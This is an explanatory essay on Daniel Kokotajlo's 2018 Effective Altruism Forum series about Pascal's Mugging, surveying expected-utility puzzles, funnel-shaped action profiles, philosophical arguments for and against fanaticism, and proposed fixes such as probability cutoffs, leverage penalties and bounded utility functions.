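# Daniel Kokotajlo's "Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities": Pascal's Mugging, Fanaticism and Longtermism

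## The mugger, the longtermist and Kokotajlo's first answer

Pascal's Mugging is a puzzle in decision theory about how much a tiny chance of an enormous benefit should count in a decision. It matters in practice to people who choose charities by estimating results, because some of the causes with the highest estimates are unlikely to succeed. In November 2018 Daniel Kokotajlo published five posts about it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. The first, *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* (Kokotajlo 2018), begins with two requests for $5.

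One request for $5 comes from a Mugger who claims to be a traveller from another dimension, where 10^10^10^10 lives are in danger (that is, 10 to the power of 10^(10^10)). He has no time to explain and does not expect anyone to believe him. He asks only for the admission that the chance he is telling the truth is at least 1 in 10^10^10^10, which would mean that the $5 saves at least one life on average. The other request comes from a "long-termist" whose organisation works to prevent human extinction. The long-termist admits that the donation will almost certainly make no difference, but says that if it does, it will save 10^40 lives, and that the chance of this is surely better than 1 in 10^40. The $5 would then also save at least one life on average.

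Both pitches rest on expected utility. To find the expected utility of an action, one lists its possible outcomes, gives each a probability and a number for how good it would be (its utility), multiplies the two, and adds up the results:

EU(A) = Σ P(i, A) × U(i, A)

Here A is the action and i runs over its outcomes. Someone who follows this rule is indifferent between a benefit of 1 for certain and a 1% chance of a benefit of 100. Kokotajlo uses the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity that provides bednets, as his standard of comparison. In his examples, giving $7,000 to AMF does about as much good as saving one life for sure, so $5 buys roughly 1/1,400 of a life, far less than "at least one life".

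Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, often most heavily, in choosing what to work on. Figures like 10^40 come from the idea that the future could hold vastly more people than the present. Kokotajlo made that number up, though he considers it conservative. Using it also requires the moral assumption that creating a life counts as saving one does, because most of those people would never exist if humanity died out. He also notes that some longtermist projects have a chance of success that is not tiny.

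Almost everyone agrees that the Mugger should get nothing. If the longtermist's calculation has the same form as the Mugger's, then perhaps the longtermist should get nothing either, and the $5 should go to AMF. Kokotajlo calls this the initial worry. It concerns only the argument for longtermist work that multiplies a large utility by a small probability. It doesn't affect other arguments he mentions, such as that we owe it to people who fought for justice in the past to see their hopes carried through.

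### Where the problem came from

The Mugging descends from Blaise Pascal's Wager of 1670. Pascal argued that if heaven is infinitely good, any chance of reaching it, however slight, outweighs every finite reward. Many people answer that infinite quantities behave strangely, so we shouldn't trust sums that contain them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) named the problem and made its stakes finite. In his version, a stranger threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he is given five dollars. The arrows are a notation for very fast growth. 3^^3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is an exponential tower of that many threes, and a fourth arrow repeats the construction on that scale. A very short computer program can specify the resulting number.

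The problem arises because such a large number can be described so briefly. Yudkowsky was thinking about Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor in which each extra bit in the shortest program that describes a hypothesis halves its prior probability. Magic powers from outside the Matrix take many bits to describe, so the stranger's story starts out exponentially improbable. But each further bit only halves the probability, while a few more symbols can increase the number of victims by vastly more. Yudkowsky imagines a probability written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying that probability by 3^^^^3 still gives, near enough, 3^^^^3. A person would laugh the stranger off, but Yudkowsky worried about a machine that would act on the calculation, and he wrote that he had no satisfactory resolution. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky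 (2013) later turned the threat into an offer to save lives, which is the form Kokotajlo uses.

The version best known to philosophers is *Pascal's mugging*, a three-page dialogue by Bostrom (2009), who credits Yudkowsky with the name. A mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to persuade Pascal to hand over his wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the man will keep his word at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal reasonably replies that the larger the promised sum, the less likely he is to get it. The mugger then claims magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will deliver on any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so the expected gain from accepting is nearly 100 happy days. Pascal wonders whether he is confused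 about infinity, but the mugger assures him that the powers are finite, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

Bostrom's mugger first gets a probability from his victim, then names a prize large enough to outweigh it. Kokotajlo's mugger can't do this, because the probability that he will keep his promise depends on how much he promises. Instead, he names a gigantic number at the start and relies on his listener to be honest about whether the probability is really small enough to offset it.

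### Why disbelief is not enough

The Mugger is almost certainly lying, but the calculation already allows for that. To refuse him on grounds of disbelief alone, one must put the chance that he is truthful below 1 in 10^10^10^10, which is a far stronger commitment than it sounds. Kokotajlo draws a chart with logarithmic axes on which each outcome is a star, placed higher the better it is and further right the less likely it is. The longtermist's 10^40 lives sit about thirty centimetres above the top of the chart. Even if the Mugger's star were a billion light years to the right, or about 10^27 centimetres, his offer would still dominate the calculation, because the star is about 10^10,000,000,000 centimetres up.

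Kokotajlo questions whether anyone could be that sure. He imagines betting with that degree of confidence once every second until the end of the universe. He thinks there would be a reasonable chance of losing at least once, even though by his count that is only 10^10^10 bets.

In his more careful argument, which he credits to Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo imagines that just after the Mugger makes his request, a hole opens in the sky, an alien shouts threats, and the Mugger pulls his listener through a portal into several days of adventures, during which he sets about saving 10^10^10^10 lives as promised. At some point, most people would decide that he had been telling the truth and that they were not hallucinating. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by how many times likelier the evidence is under one than under the other. If the Mugger's story started with a probability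 of 1 in 10^10^10^10, it could overtake hallucination only if the adventure were something like 10^10^10^10 times likelier under his story than under hallucination. A few days of experience can't provide evidence that strong, so anyone who would eventually believe him must have given his story a higher probability from the beginning.

One reader of the first post objected that the probabilities of rival hypotheses cannot add up to more than 1, so giving the Mugger's hypothesis a generous probability might mean being inconsistent elsewhere. Kokotajlo replied that making this into an argument would require finding at least 10^10^10^10 hypotheses as plausible as the Mugger's. That would be hard, because with a hundred characters to choose from, there are only 10^2,000 different texts a thousand characters long, and longer stories tend to be less plausible.

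Another reader pointed out that if you were known to pay muggers, every passer-by could try the same trick. But even a lifetime of being robbed is a finite and rather small loss compared with what the mugger promises. Kokotajlo added that a policy against paying muggers would not remove the general problem, because if you follow expected-utility calculations, you can "mug yourself" by thinking up ever more ridiculous hypotheses and pursuing them.

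### The first answer

Kokotajlo's own answer, in the second post, leaves the Mugger's probability where it is and asks what else the $5 might do.

Kokotajlo first lists what must be true for the payment to save 10^10^10^10 lives. Other dimensions must exist and be within reach. They must be large enough to hold that many people, yet easy enough to cross that one traveller can affect them all. All those people's fates must depend on whether the traveller has $5, and he must have chosen this person to ask, with no time to explain and no gadget to prove his story. Kokotajlo compares this with a story in which the money goes to AMF instead and saves a child from malaria. The child grows up to be a genius who discovers how to tunnel between dimensions, and people use the discovery to find and rescue 10^10^10^10 people in danger on the other side. This story also requires a long string of very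 unlikely events, but it is not obviously less likely than the traveller's, and Kokotajlo thinks one could argue that it is more likely.

The Mugger drew attention to one outcome of one action, but a comparison of expected utilities has to include all the outcomes of every action under consideration. Let N be the 10^10^10^10 lives, p the chance that paying the Mugger saves them, and q the chance that spending the same money on bednets does. This outcome then adds (p − q) × N to the expected utility of paying relative to buying bednets. If q is larger than p, this term is negative, and raising N strengthens the case against paying. The Mugger needs to show that p is larger than q, which he has not tried to do.

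Bostrom's mugger argues that an assertion is at least slight evidence for what it asserts, and a commenter under Yudkowsky's essay observed that people keep their word more often than they would by chance. Others in that thread answered that what we know about human honesty may not apply to a being from outside the universe, and that if the speaker is an ordinary man, he has begun by telling an outrageous lie for profit. Nobody can settle this by measuring p and q, so Kokotajlo claims only that we have "no particular reason" to think that paying has the higher expected utility. That is enough to answer someone who has offered only a number, but it doesn't prove that the two chances are equal. With N this large, even a minute difference between them would decide the matter, as Yudkowsky had already seen in 2007.

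The same reply fails against the longtermist. Somebody who wants to prevent human extinction has a better chance by giving to a reputable organisation that works on it directly than by saving a random child from malaria, though that child might grow up to prevent it. Both routes are long chains of unlikely events, but the one through the child is clearly longer. So in this case there is a reason to think p is larger than q, even without knowing how large either is. This reasoning assumes that the direct work is more likely to help than to do harm, and a commenter on the first post complained that arguments of this kind usually take that for granted.

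A different commenter had anticipated much of this answer, objecting that the expected utilities in the first post's examples were "assigned using inconsistent methodologies". The commenter argued that if some actions can affect the long-run future, nearly all can. For example, an election may lead to extinction, and a person saved from malaria may cause or prevent it. Anyone who counts a new and larger kind of consequence in favour of one option therefore has to look for it in the other options too. Once they do, differences of 10^100 in expected utility disappear unless there is overwhelming evidence for them. Kokotajlo replied that the first post had allowed each action only two outcomes, success or no effect, and that the second post would drop this restriction and reason in much the way the commenter described.

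The comment also affects the longtermist's comparison between direct work and bednets. In an invented example, $5 of direct work has a 1 in 10^15 chance of preventing extinction and $5 of bednets has a 1 in 10^18 chance. With 10^40 lives at stake, the direct work is worth 10^25 lives in expectation and the bednets 10^22. The direct work is still a thousand times better, but its advantage would be vastly larger if we counted only the children who sleep under the bednets.

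Kokotajlo does not think this solves the problem. Once we count strange and enormous outcomes for every action, they may outweigh the ordinary ones. He calls this pattern a funnel-shaped action profile.

### Publication and reception

The posts came out on 8, 10, 14, 15 and 20 November 2018, the last of them an appendix and bibliography. The Centre for Effective Altruism funded the work. Kokotajlo wrote the series as one piece and split it up because a single post would have been very long. After several readers objected to simplifications that the second post removes, he wondered in the comments whether splitting it had been a mistake. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, now lists him as a former OpenAI researcher and executive director of the AI Futures Project. The series is on the Effective Altruism Forum, where his username is kokotajlod. His forum profile directs readers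 to LessWrong, a related discussion site, for most of his writing, but no LessWrong copy of this series has turned up.

The forum's response was respectable but small. The five posts have 30, 35, 22, 34 and 10 points from readers' votes and 39 comments in total, while one post by another author from the same fortnight has 157 points. But people have continued to use the series in arguments about longtermism. In December 2020 Masrani objected in *A case against strong longtermism* that expected values over all possible futures are undefined. A commenter whom others in the thread call Owen granted the technical point, argued that expected values remain a useful tool, and "particularly" recommended Kokotajlo's posts to anyone wanting more on the subject. Elsewhere on the forum, a commenter who thought a post had misused the term "Pascal's mugging" quoted Kokotajlo's remark that it would be naive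 to call longtermists its victims.

No academic work is known to cite or answer the series. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, propose a "many muggers" response that stays within classical decision theory. It is similar to Kokotajlo's first answer.

Several years after the posts appeared, Kokotajlo added a note to the page that collects them, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities*. He writes that he still stands by the series and considers it an important contribution, especially for readers new to the topic. His reason is that seeing the problem as a funnel, he estimates, cuts through 85% of the solutions people usually propose and makes the costs and benefits of another 10% obvious.

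## Should we follow expected utility wherever it leads?

Kokotajlo's first answer to the Mugger depends on counting every outcome of every action, including the strange ones. But there may be no good place to stop counting, and the total may never settle on a value. Two gambling games show how this can happen even when every prize is finite.

### The St Petersburg and Pasadena games

In the St Petersburg game, which dates from 1713, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, she receives 2^n units of utility. The chance of this is 1/2^n, so each possible outcome adds 1/2^n × 2^n = 1 to the expected utility. There are infinitely many outcomes, so the total is infinite, and anyone who follows expected utility should give up any finite good for a single play.

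Limiting the game to its first N outcomes makes its expected utility N, which is finite but still absurdly high when N is large. If N is a billion, a play is worth a billion units, even though there is a 127/128 chance that the first heads comes within seven tosses and the prize is at most 128 units. A ticket seller could double the price by pointing out another billion outcomes with no real prospect of happening. Kokotajlo treats this and the Mugging as forms of one problem, though Hiller and Hasan argue that the Mugging is deeper.

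In the Pasadena game, gains alternate with losses. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player gains 2^n/n when n is odd and loses 2^n/n when n is even. The contributions to expected utility are then:

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

In this order the sum approaches about 0.69. If we take two gains for every loss, 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + …, it approaches about 1.04, even though each term appears exactly once. Other orders can give any number, positive or negative. Expected utility is supposed to depend only on the prizes and their probabilities, which come in no particular order, so this game's expected utility is undefined.

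### How a bednet donation becomes a funnel

Kokotajlo thinks that we play games like these every day. The main effect of a $7,000 donation to AMF is to save about one life, so the expected utility sum starts near 1. Less likely possibilities, such as a net killing someone, a surviving child going on to cure cancer, or a shipment somehow starting a world war, barely change the sum because they are more improbable than they are good or bad. It is much less likely that a net saves a visitor from another dimension who goes on to rescue 10^10^10^10 people, or to kill that many. The probability is extremely small, but the number of lives more than makes up for it.

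Suppose, for example, that the strange outcomes have probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on, and utilities of −100, +10,000, −1,000,000 and so on. They contribute −10, +100, −1,000 and so on to the expected utility. Starting from one life saved, the running total goes 1, −9, 91, −909, 9,091, swinging more widely with each step and never settling on a value.

On Kokotajlo's chart, the outcomes of such an action spread out above and below the middle line as they become less likely, so he calls the profile funnel-shaped. If probabilities shrank faster than utilities grew, the profile would narrow like a bullet and we could ignore the far end. With a funnel-shaped profile, the expected utility over all outcomes is undefined. If we leave out everything below some tiny probability, we get a number, but it depends mostly on the outcomes just above the cutoff. We can't defend this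 rough calculation in the usual way, as an approximation to the ideal one, because the ideal calculation has no answer.

### Why real actions might have this shape

Kokotajlo gives several arguments that every action has a funnel, which a few stories about interdimensional visitors don't prove. All of the arguments assume that utility has no upper limit.

One of them makes precise the thought experiment in which the Mugger takes his listener through a portal. Let T be the hypothesis that the Mugger is telling the truth, and E the days of adventure that follow. The rival hypothesis, B, is that the listener is a Boltzmann brain, meaning a brain that formed by chance from drifting particles, complete with false memories. Kokotajlo prefers this to ordinary hallucination because it is even less likely and physicists can estimate its probability. By Bayes' rule:

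P(T | E) / P(B | E) = [P(T) / P(B)] × [P(E | T) / P(E | B)]

If the listener ends up thinking T more likely than B, the left side is greater than 1. Since P(E | T) can't be more than 1, it follows that:

P(T) > P(B) × P(E | B)

Kokotajlo puts P(B) at about 1 in e^(10^66) and, assuming the adventure contains about 10^12 bits of information, P(E | B) at about 1 in 2^(10^12). The product is greater than 1 in 10^(10^66), so the listener must have given the Mugger's story at least that much probability before the portal opened. This is absurdly small, but it is vastly larger than 0.1^10^10^10, which is 1 in 10^(10^10,000,000,000). The conclusion still holds if we replace the brain with a whole star system that formed by chance, at perhaps 1 in e^(10^100).

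The argument assumes that the listener updates by Bayes' rule and would eventually believe the Mugger. Someone could consistently never believe the Mugger, but even after a lifetime of travel between dimensions they would have to think it more likely that they were a Boltzmann brain. To produce a whole funnel, the argument also has to work for larger and larger promises. It is weaker for those, because a trip through a portal is good evidence that other dimensions exist but poor evidence about how many people live in them.

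A more general argument from complexity assumes open-mindedness (also called regularity), which means giving a probability above zero to every possibility that one's evidence doesn't logically rule out. These possibilities include hypotheses of the form "a genie creates an outcome whose value is the number that program X prints". Under Solomonoff induction, the version of Occam's razor behind Yudkowsky's original puzzle, a hypothesis whose shortest description is K bits long has a prior probability of about 2^−K. The largest number that a program of a given length can print before it stops grows like the Busy Beaver function, which eventually overtakes every function that a computer can calculate, including 2^K. Utility times probability therefore grows without limit across these hypotheses.

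A harsher penalty for complexity wouldn't help if a computer could calculate that penalty. The argument assumes that utility is computable and that the prior depends on complexity alone. It might not apply to a "leverage penalty", which also makes a hypothesis less likely the more good you could do if it were true. A related proof by de Blanc (2007) covers utility functions that depend only on perceptions, and Kokotajlo warns that it may not generalise much.

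The philosopher Alan Hájek and the psychologist Michael Smithson (2012) give an argument that assumes less than this. If you are open-minded, you give some probability q to the hypothesis that your next action will start a St Petersburg game. However small q is, q times the game's infinite expected utility is still infinite. In Kokotajlo's version the prizes are 2^(10^n), so outcome n adds q × 2^(10^n − n), and the contributions themselves grow rapidly. Even if q is 1 in 2^1,000,000, the seventh outcome alone adds 2^8,999,993. Apart from unbounded utility, the argument assumes only that q isn't exactly zero, which makes it the hardest of the arguments to resist. Hájek responds by giving up open-mindedness.

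### Does the funnel slope upward?

A commenter on the second post doubted that the funnel is symmetrical. They argued that bednets are more likely to please interdimensional travellers than to displease them, so the funnel should slope upward. They added that most bizarre outcomes would be neither very good nor very bad, so each new batch should have a modest expected value. Kokotajlo replied that he wasn't assuming symmetry and that the many middling outcomes don't affect his conclusion. Most new possibilities hardly change the running total, but every so often one makes everything before it "look like a rounding error" and may flip the total's sign, and this never stops. A slope steep enough to prevent the flips would make the total infinite, and if other actions had the same slope, we still couldn't rank them.

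The commenter also pointed out that nobody had modelled the remote effects of a real intervention to see how they are distributed. Kokotajlo agreed that if the profiles are not funnel-shaped, the problem is moot. But he was troubled by how much the funnel resembles the history of effective altruism. People started with global poverty, moved to animals and then to the end of the world, and in some cases reached simulations and alternate universes. This may not be progress, since anyone who keeps adding possibilities to an expected value calculation would predictably do the same. The commenter thought people were simply taking the easiest opportunities first.

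Another reader asked why we shouldn't accept the result and reject utilitarianism instead. Kokotajlo answered that he thinks utilitarianism as normally conceived is wrong, partly because it makes all actions equally choiceworthy when all their expected utilities are undefined.

Better arithmetic solves part of the problem. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) gives exact values to infinite sums using the hyperreal numbers, which add infinite and infinitely small numbers to the ordinary ones. Each sum is represented by the sequence of its running totals. For 1 + 1 + 1 + … the sequence is 1, 2, 3, …, which Ord calls ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … is exactly 2ω. The St Petersburg game then has a definite infinite value, and a 50% chance of playing is worth half as much as playing for certain. The value still depends on the order of summing. It is ω if we add the outcomes toss by toss, but only about log2(ω),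 a much smaller infinity, if we add them by utility level (1, 2, 3, 4, …).

A sum is harder to evaluate when its running total keeps changing sign. The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …. To assign the sum a hyperreal value, we have to choose between the totals in odd positions and those in even positions. The odd positions (1, 2, 3, …) give ω/2 + 1/2, and the even positions (−1, −2, −3, …) give −ω/2. Either choice is consistent, so Ord treats it as indeterminate whether the sum is positive. A funnel whose total keeps changing sign has the same problem. We can still make some comparisons, because adding 7 to one term raises the sum by exactly 7 on either choice. If two actions had exactly the same strange outcomes with the same probabilities, we could compare them by their ordinary effects, but Kokotajlo sees no reason to expect a perfect match.

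### The case for fanaticism

Some philosophers think we should accept fanaticism, the thesis that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a sufficiently greater good. Accepting it doesn't repair undefined sums, but the thesis can be stated for finite goods alone. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) compares Safe, which gives value v for certain, with Risky, which gives value V with probability ε and otherwise nothing. According to fanaticism, for every v and every ε above zero, some finite V is large enough to make Risky better. Wilkinson admits that this is counterintuitive, but argues for it without assuming expected utility.

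The simplest argument uses a chain of trades. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for ten years with probability 0.999, then for 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Every trade looks good because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10^21, and the person dies that night. To avoid this ending, one must either refuse some trade or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

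Wilkinson puts more weight on an argument about ancient Egypt. Critics of maximising average welfare have long complained that it makes the decision to have a child today depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism face the same problem even if they maximise total welfare, where Egypt seems irrelevant because it adds the same amount to every option.

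If you reject fanaticism, then for some v and ε, Risky is no better than Safe no matter how large V is. To keep the arithmetic easy, let v be one life, ε 1 in 1,000 and V a million lives, though most people would turn down Risky only at much smaller probabilities. You also don't know how much value there was in ancient Egypt. Suppose your uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails, with a 50% chance that the true value is within 1,000 lives of your central estimate. Since you care about total value, you are choosing between Safe plus Egypt and Risky plus Egypt.

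Risky is now more likely than Safe to reach any given level of total value. For a level at the centre of the curve, Safe makes the difference only if Egypt leaves the total less than one life short, which has a probability of about 0.0003. Risky makes the difference if it succeeds and Egypt leaves the total no more than a million lives short, which has a probability of about 1/1,000 × 1/2, or 0.0005. Because the tails are so thick, Risky is ahead at every other level too. When one option is at least as likely as another to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some, it stochastically dominates the other, and very few decision theorists would deny that it is better. This commits you to preferring Risky now, purely because you are unsure about events that your choice can't affect. A fanatic avoids this reversal by preferring Risky from the start, once V is large enough.

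Wilkinson then supposes that the uncertainty is about how much value there was in the ancient Indus Valley, where archaeologists have much left to discover. If you could learn the exact amount through years of research, it would add a fixed value to both options, whatever it was, and you would go back to thinking Risky no better than Safe. So you must prefer Risky today while knowing that you would change your mind whatever you learned. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

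Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, shows that the premises of the Indus Valley argument contradict one another. The argument relies on Negative Reflection, the principle that if one option would be no better than another whatever you learned about some question, it is no better now. But fanatics violate this principle too. If fanaticism is true, there are games like St Petersburg that are better than any of their own prizes. If two such games use separate coins and the second has slightly better prizes, the second is better because it stochastically dominates the first. Yet whatever prize the second game pays, that prize is worse than a chance to play the first. Negative Reflection and stochastic dominance therefore imply that fanaticism is false, so they can't be used to support it.

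Russell also tests the intuition behind the Egypt argument, which is that adding the same distant events to two options never changes which is better. Let W be a lottery that creates 2, 4, 8, … happy lives with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, and let X and Y be lotteries that create 1, 3, 7, … lives with the same probabilities. W is better than X and better than Y. If the intuition is right, then W here and W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there.

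But we can link the lotteries with one extra coin flip. If the coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one life fewer than twice as many as W does. If it lands tails, they swap. X and Y keep their original probabilities, but together they always create twice as many lives as W. The two packages are identical, so neither can be better. Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance and cares only about the number of happy lives must therefore accept that distant events sometimes matter, whether or not they are a fanatic.

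This weakens Wilkinson's case without refuting fanaticism. The principles support fanaticism again when Russell restricts them to finitely many possibilities and adds some further assumptions, and Russell is unsure whether fanaticism is true. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, defends the common-sense view against fanaticism more firmly. Barrett argues that fanatics face nearly the same problems as everyone else, so those problems are no reason to give up the common-sense view. Barrett adds that fanaticism would in practice have us constantly looking for tiny differences in our chances of producing infinite value.

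### How a fanatic can end up worse off

Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, argues that fanatical preferences are irrational, using a game that is better than all its prizes. The construction starts with a poor outcome and a better one, O1. If fanaticism is true, there is an outcome O2 so good that a 1 in 4 chance of it, with the poor outcome otherwise, is better than O1 for certain. There is also an O3 so good that a 1 in 8 chance of it is better than O2, and so on. The player tosses a coin until it lands tails, and wins O1 if that takes one toss, O2 if it takes two, and so on. This game offers a 1 in 4 chance of O2, and every other prize is better than the poor outcome, so the game is better than O1. The same reasoning applies to every other prize, so a fanatic prefers playing the game to anything she could win from it.

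Suppose she must choose between two tickets whose prizes depend on tosses of a blue coin. Ticket A gives O2 if the first tails comes on toss one, O3 if it comes on toss two, and so on. Ticket B gives O3, O4 and so on, so its prize is better than A's however the coin lands. But if she takes B, then after seeing her prize she may swap it for a new game with a green coin, which gives O1, O2, O3 and so on. She will always want to swap, because she prefers the game to any particular prize. She foresees that choosing B means ending up with the green game, which is worse than A, so she chooses A. She is then certain to get less than if she had taken B and kept the prize.

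She could resolve at the start to keep B's prize, but she would then have to act against her later preferences, and Tarsney doubts that a past decision can require this of her. Tarsney thinks her best reply is that even rational people can't always avoid such losses when there are infinitely many possibilities. No casino could run this game, but an open-minded person can't dismiss it for that reason, because she already gives some probability to games of this kind. Tarsney counts the argument heavily against fanaticism, but thinks rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and of its opposite.

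## Seven ways to change the reasoning, and their costs

In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities solutions*, the third post of the series, Kokotajlo names three principles that look reasonable one at a time: open-mindedness, an unbounded utility function, and choosing the action with the highest expected utility. The first two together usually produce funnel-shaped profiles, and maximising expected utility over a funnel gives absurd advice or none at all. Kokotajlo compares this to an impossibility theorem, because we can't keep all three principles.

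He describes seven ways out, all of them controversial. Two change the probabilities, two change the utilities and three change the decision rule.

### Changing the probabilities

The simplest change is to ignore every possibility below some probability. Hájek does this by giving up open-mindedness and assigning some possibilities a probability of exactly zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith (2014) and Bradley Monton (2019) defended ignoring small probabilities only when making decisions, which Kokotajlo thinks is the better version. Under Hájek's version, no evidence could convince someone who gave the Mugger's story zero probability, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero.

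Any particular cutoff for ignoring small probabilities looks arbitrary. A commenter on the post suggested setting it where chances of preventing extinction become so small that humanity couldn't "buy" enough of them to have a reasonable hope of survival. The commenter also doubted that anyone using speculative models can tell a chance of one in a trillion from one in a hundred trillion.

A cutoff also makes the verdict depend on how finely we divide the outcomes. Suppose we ignore any outcome less likely than 1 in a million, and a project has a 1 in 500,000 chance of saving a million lives. That chance is above the cutoff, so the project is worth two lives in expectation. But if success is equally likely to come on any day of the week, and we count each day as a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 3.5 million. We then ignore all seven and value the project at nothing.

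Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, examines several more careful versions. One of them, tail discounting, avoids this problem. It ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best and removes a small slice of probability from each end. If the slice is 1 in a million, the project above keeps half of its 2 in a million chance of success. The project is then worth about one life, whether we list success as one outcome or seven.

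But tail discounting can still lead to a sure loss. Suppose X is a 2 in a million chance of saving ten million lives, and Y saves five lives for certain. After the rule removes the top slice, X is worth about ten lives and beats Y. Now suppose you get your chosen option if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The chance that X succeeds falls to 1 in a million, and the rule removes all of it, so Y looks better. You would pay a little to switch from X to Y before the toss, and if the coin landed heads you would pay again to switch back. Keeping X would have left you better off either way. Kosonen considers several ways to avoid such losses but concludes that the problem remains a difficult challenge for anyone who discounts small probabilities.

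In a later survey, *Tiny probabilities of great value*, Kosonen describes a version that needs no numerical cutoff. You take for granted everything you know, then maximise expected utility. This defeats the Mugger only if you know that he is lying, not just that he almost certainly is.

### The leverage penalty

Another approach is to keep every possibility but argue that probabilities fall faster than utilities grow. A penalty for complexity alone can't achieve this, because short programs can produce huge numbers. A leverage penalty depends instead on the size of the opportunity. It reduces the prior probability that you can help X people by a factor of about X, on top of any penalty for complexity.

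*Pascal's Muggle* gives a rationale for this that Yudkowsky credits to the economist Robin Hanson. If only a few decisions can settle any one person's fate, then only a few people can ever decide the fate of the same X people. A person picked at random from everyone who exists therefore has roughly a 1/X chance of being in that position.

With this penalty, the Mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. Suppose he produces evidence that is a million times more likely if he is honest than if he isn't. The prior of 1/X rises to about 1,000,000/X, and multiplying that by X lives gives an expected value of about a million lives, whatever X is. If he offers no evidence, his promise is worth about one life before the penalty for complexity and far less after it.

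The penalty causes trouble when the evidence is very good. Yudkowsky imagines a mugger who offers to save a googolplex lives, or 10^(10^100), and tears open the sky to prove his powers. A listener who first gave his claim a probability of one in a googolplex would need about 10^100 bits of evidence to believe him. No human brain can take in that much, and it would always be likelier that her neurons had rearranged themselves by chance than that he was telling the truth. The evidence makes the offer valuable enough that she should still pay the $5, but she would remain almost certain that he was lying. She would also have to reject a simple physical theory that fitted every observation if it implied that our descendants could create a googolplex people.

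The numbers are less extreme for the universe we can observe. Yudkowsky supposes that it could support about 10^80 centuries of life, whose fate depends on the hundred billion humans who have lived so far. The penalty makes the prior probability of being one of those humans about 1 in 10^68. About 226 bits of evidence can overcome that, and the eyes send the brain roughly a million bits every second. Yudkowsky found the listener's state of mind unsatisfactory but could see no better prior than one that combines the two penalties.

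Kokotajlo doubts that the leverage penalty will work. He finds it hard to think of a reason for penalising large opportunities to do good, other than that it would solve this problem, and the other arguments for funnels would still need answers. Hanson offers a reason, but it has odd results. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked whether bystanders, who have no leverage, are free to believe the mugger when the person he is talking to can't.

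*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a later forum post, argues that the most promising way to justify refusing the Mugger is to be extremely confident that he is lying or mistaken. It accepts that evidence might overcome such priors, and that they would still allow some long-shot gambles.

### Changing the utilities

Kokotajlo's own preference is for a bounded utility function. A crude version would count each life saved as 1 until the total reached some limit B, and count any further lives as nothing. Few people like this, because saving more lives always seems better. A gentler version lets each additional life count for slightly less, for example:

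U(n) = B × n / (n + B)

Here n is the number of lives saved. If B is 10^10, saving one life counts as almost exactly 1, saving ten billion counts as five billion, and saving 10^10^10^10 counts as just under ten billion. Saving more lives is always better, but no offer can be worth more than 10^10. If $5 spent on bednets saves 1/1,400 of a life, buying bednets is better than paying the Mugger whenever the chance that he will keep his promise is below about 1 in 14 trillion, however many lives he names. A bound also ensures that every expected utility sum converges to a finite value.

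Some ordinary values seem to work like this. For example, having a thousand friends is less than a hundred times better than having ten. A bound also fits many people's intuitions about extreme numbers. They think it would be foolish to give up a 99.999% chance of everyone living happily for a trillion years in return for a 1 in 10^100 chance of everyone living happily for longer, no matter how much longer.

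On the other hand, saving someone's life matters just as much to them however many others you save, so it is hard to see why it should matter less to you. A bound also encourages recklessness about disasters. Kokotajlo imagines a coin toss that gives you one day of happiness on heads and has everyone tortured for a trillion days on tails. Someone whose utility function has nearly reached its lower limit would gladly swap this for two days of happiness on heads and everyone tortured forever on tails, because the extra torture barely lowers their utility.

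If the bound applies to the whole world and not just to what you add to it, the importance of your actions depends partly on distant events. Kokotajlo points out that discovering a human civilisation that flourished for eighty thousand years in the remote past would make our altruistic work less important. Wilkinson raises the same problem against opponents of fanaticism, using ancient Egypt as the example. Kosonen adds that if value is the sum of everyone's well-being, a bounded theory sometimes recommends options that are better for no one and worse for some.

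Smith and Hájek object that rationality is supposed to tell us how to pursue our ends, not what those ends should be. Someone could have an unbounded utility function, and that person should have a rational way to answer the Mugger. If so, perhaps everyone else should use it too. Kokotajlo replies that the complaint applies equally to Hájek's own solution, because telling us what to believe isn't the job of practical rationality either. The bounded view also has mathematical support, since the standard sets of axioms from which theorists derive expected utility typically require utilities to be bounded, as Kosonen's survey notes.

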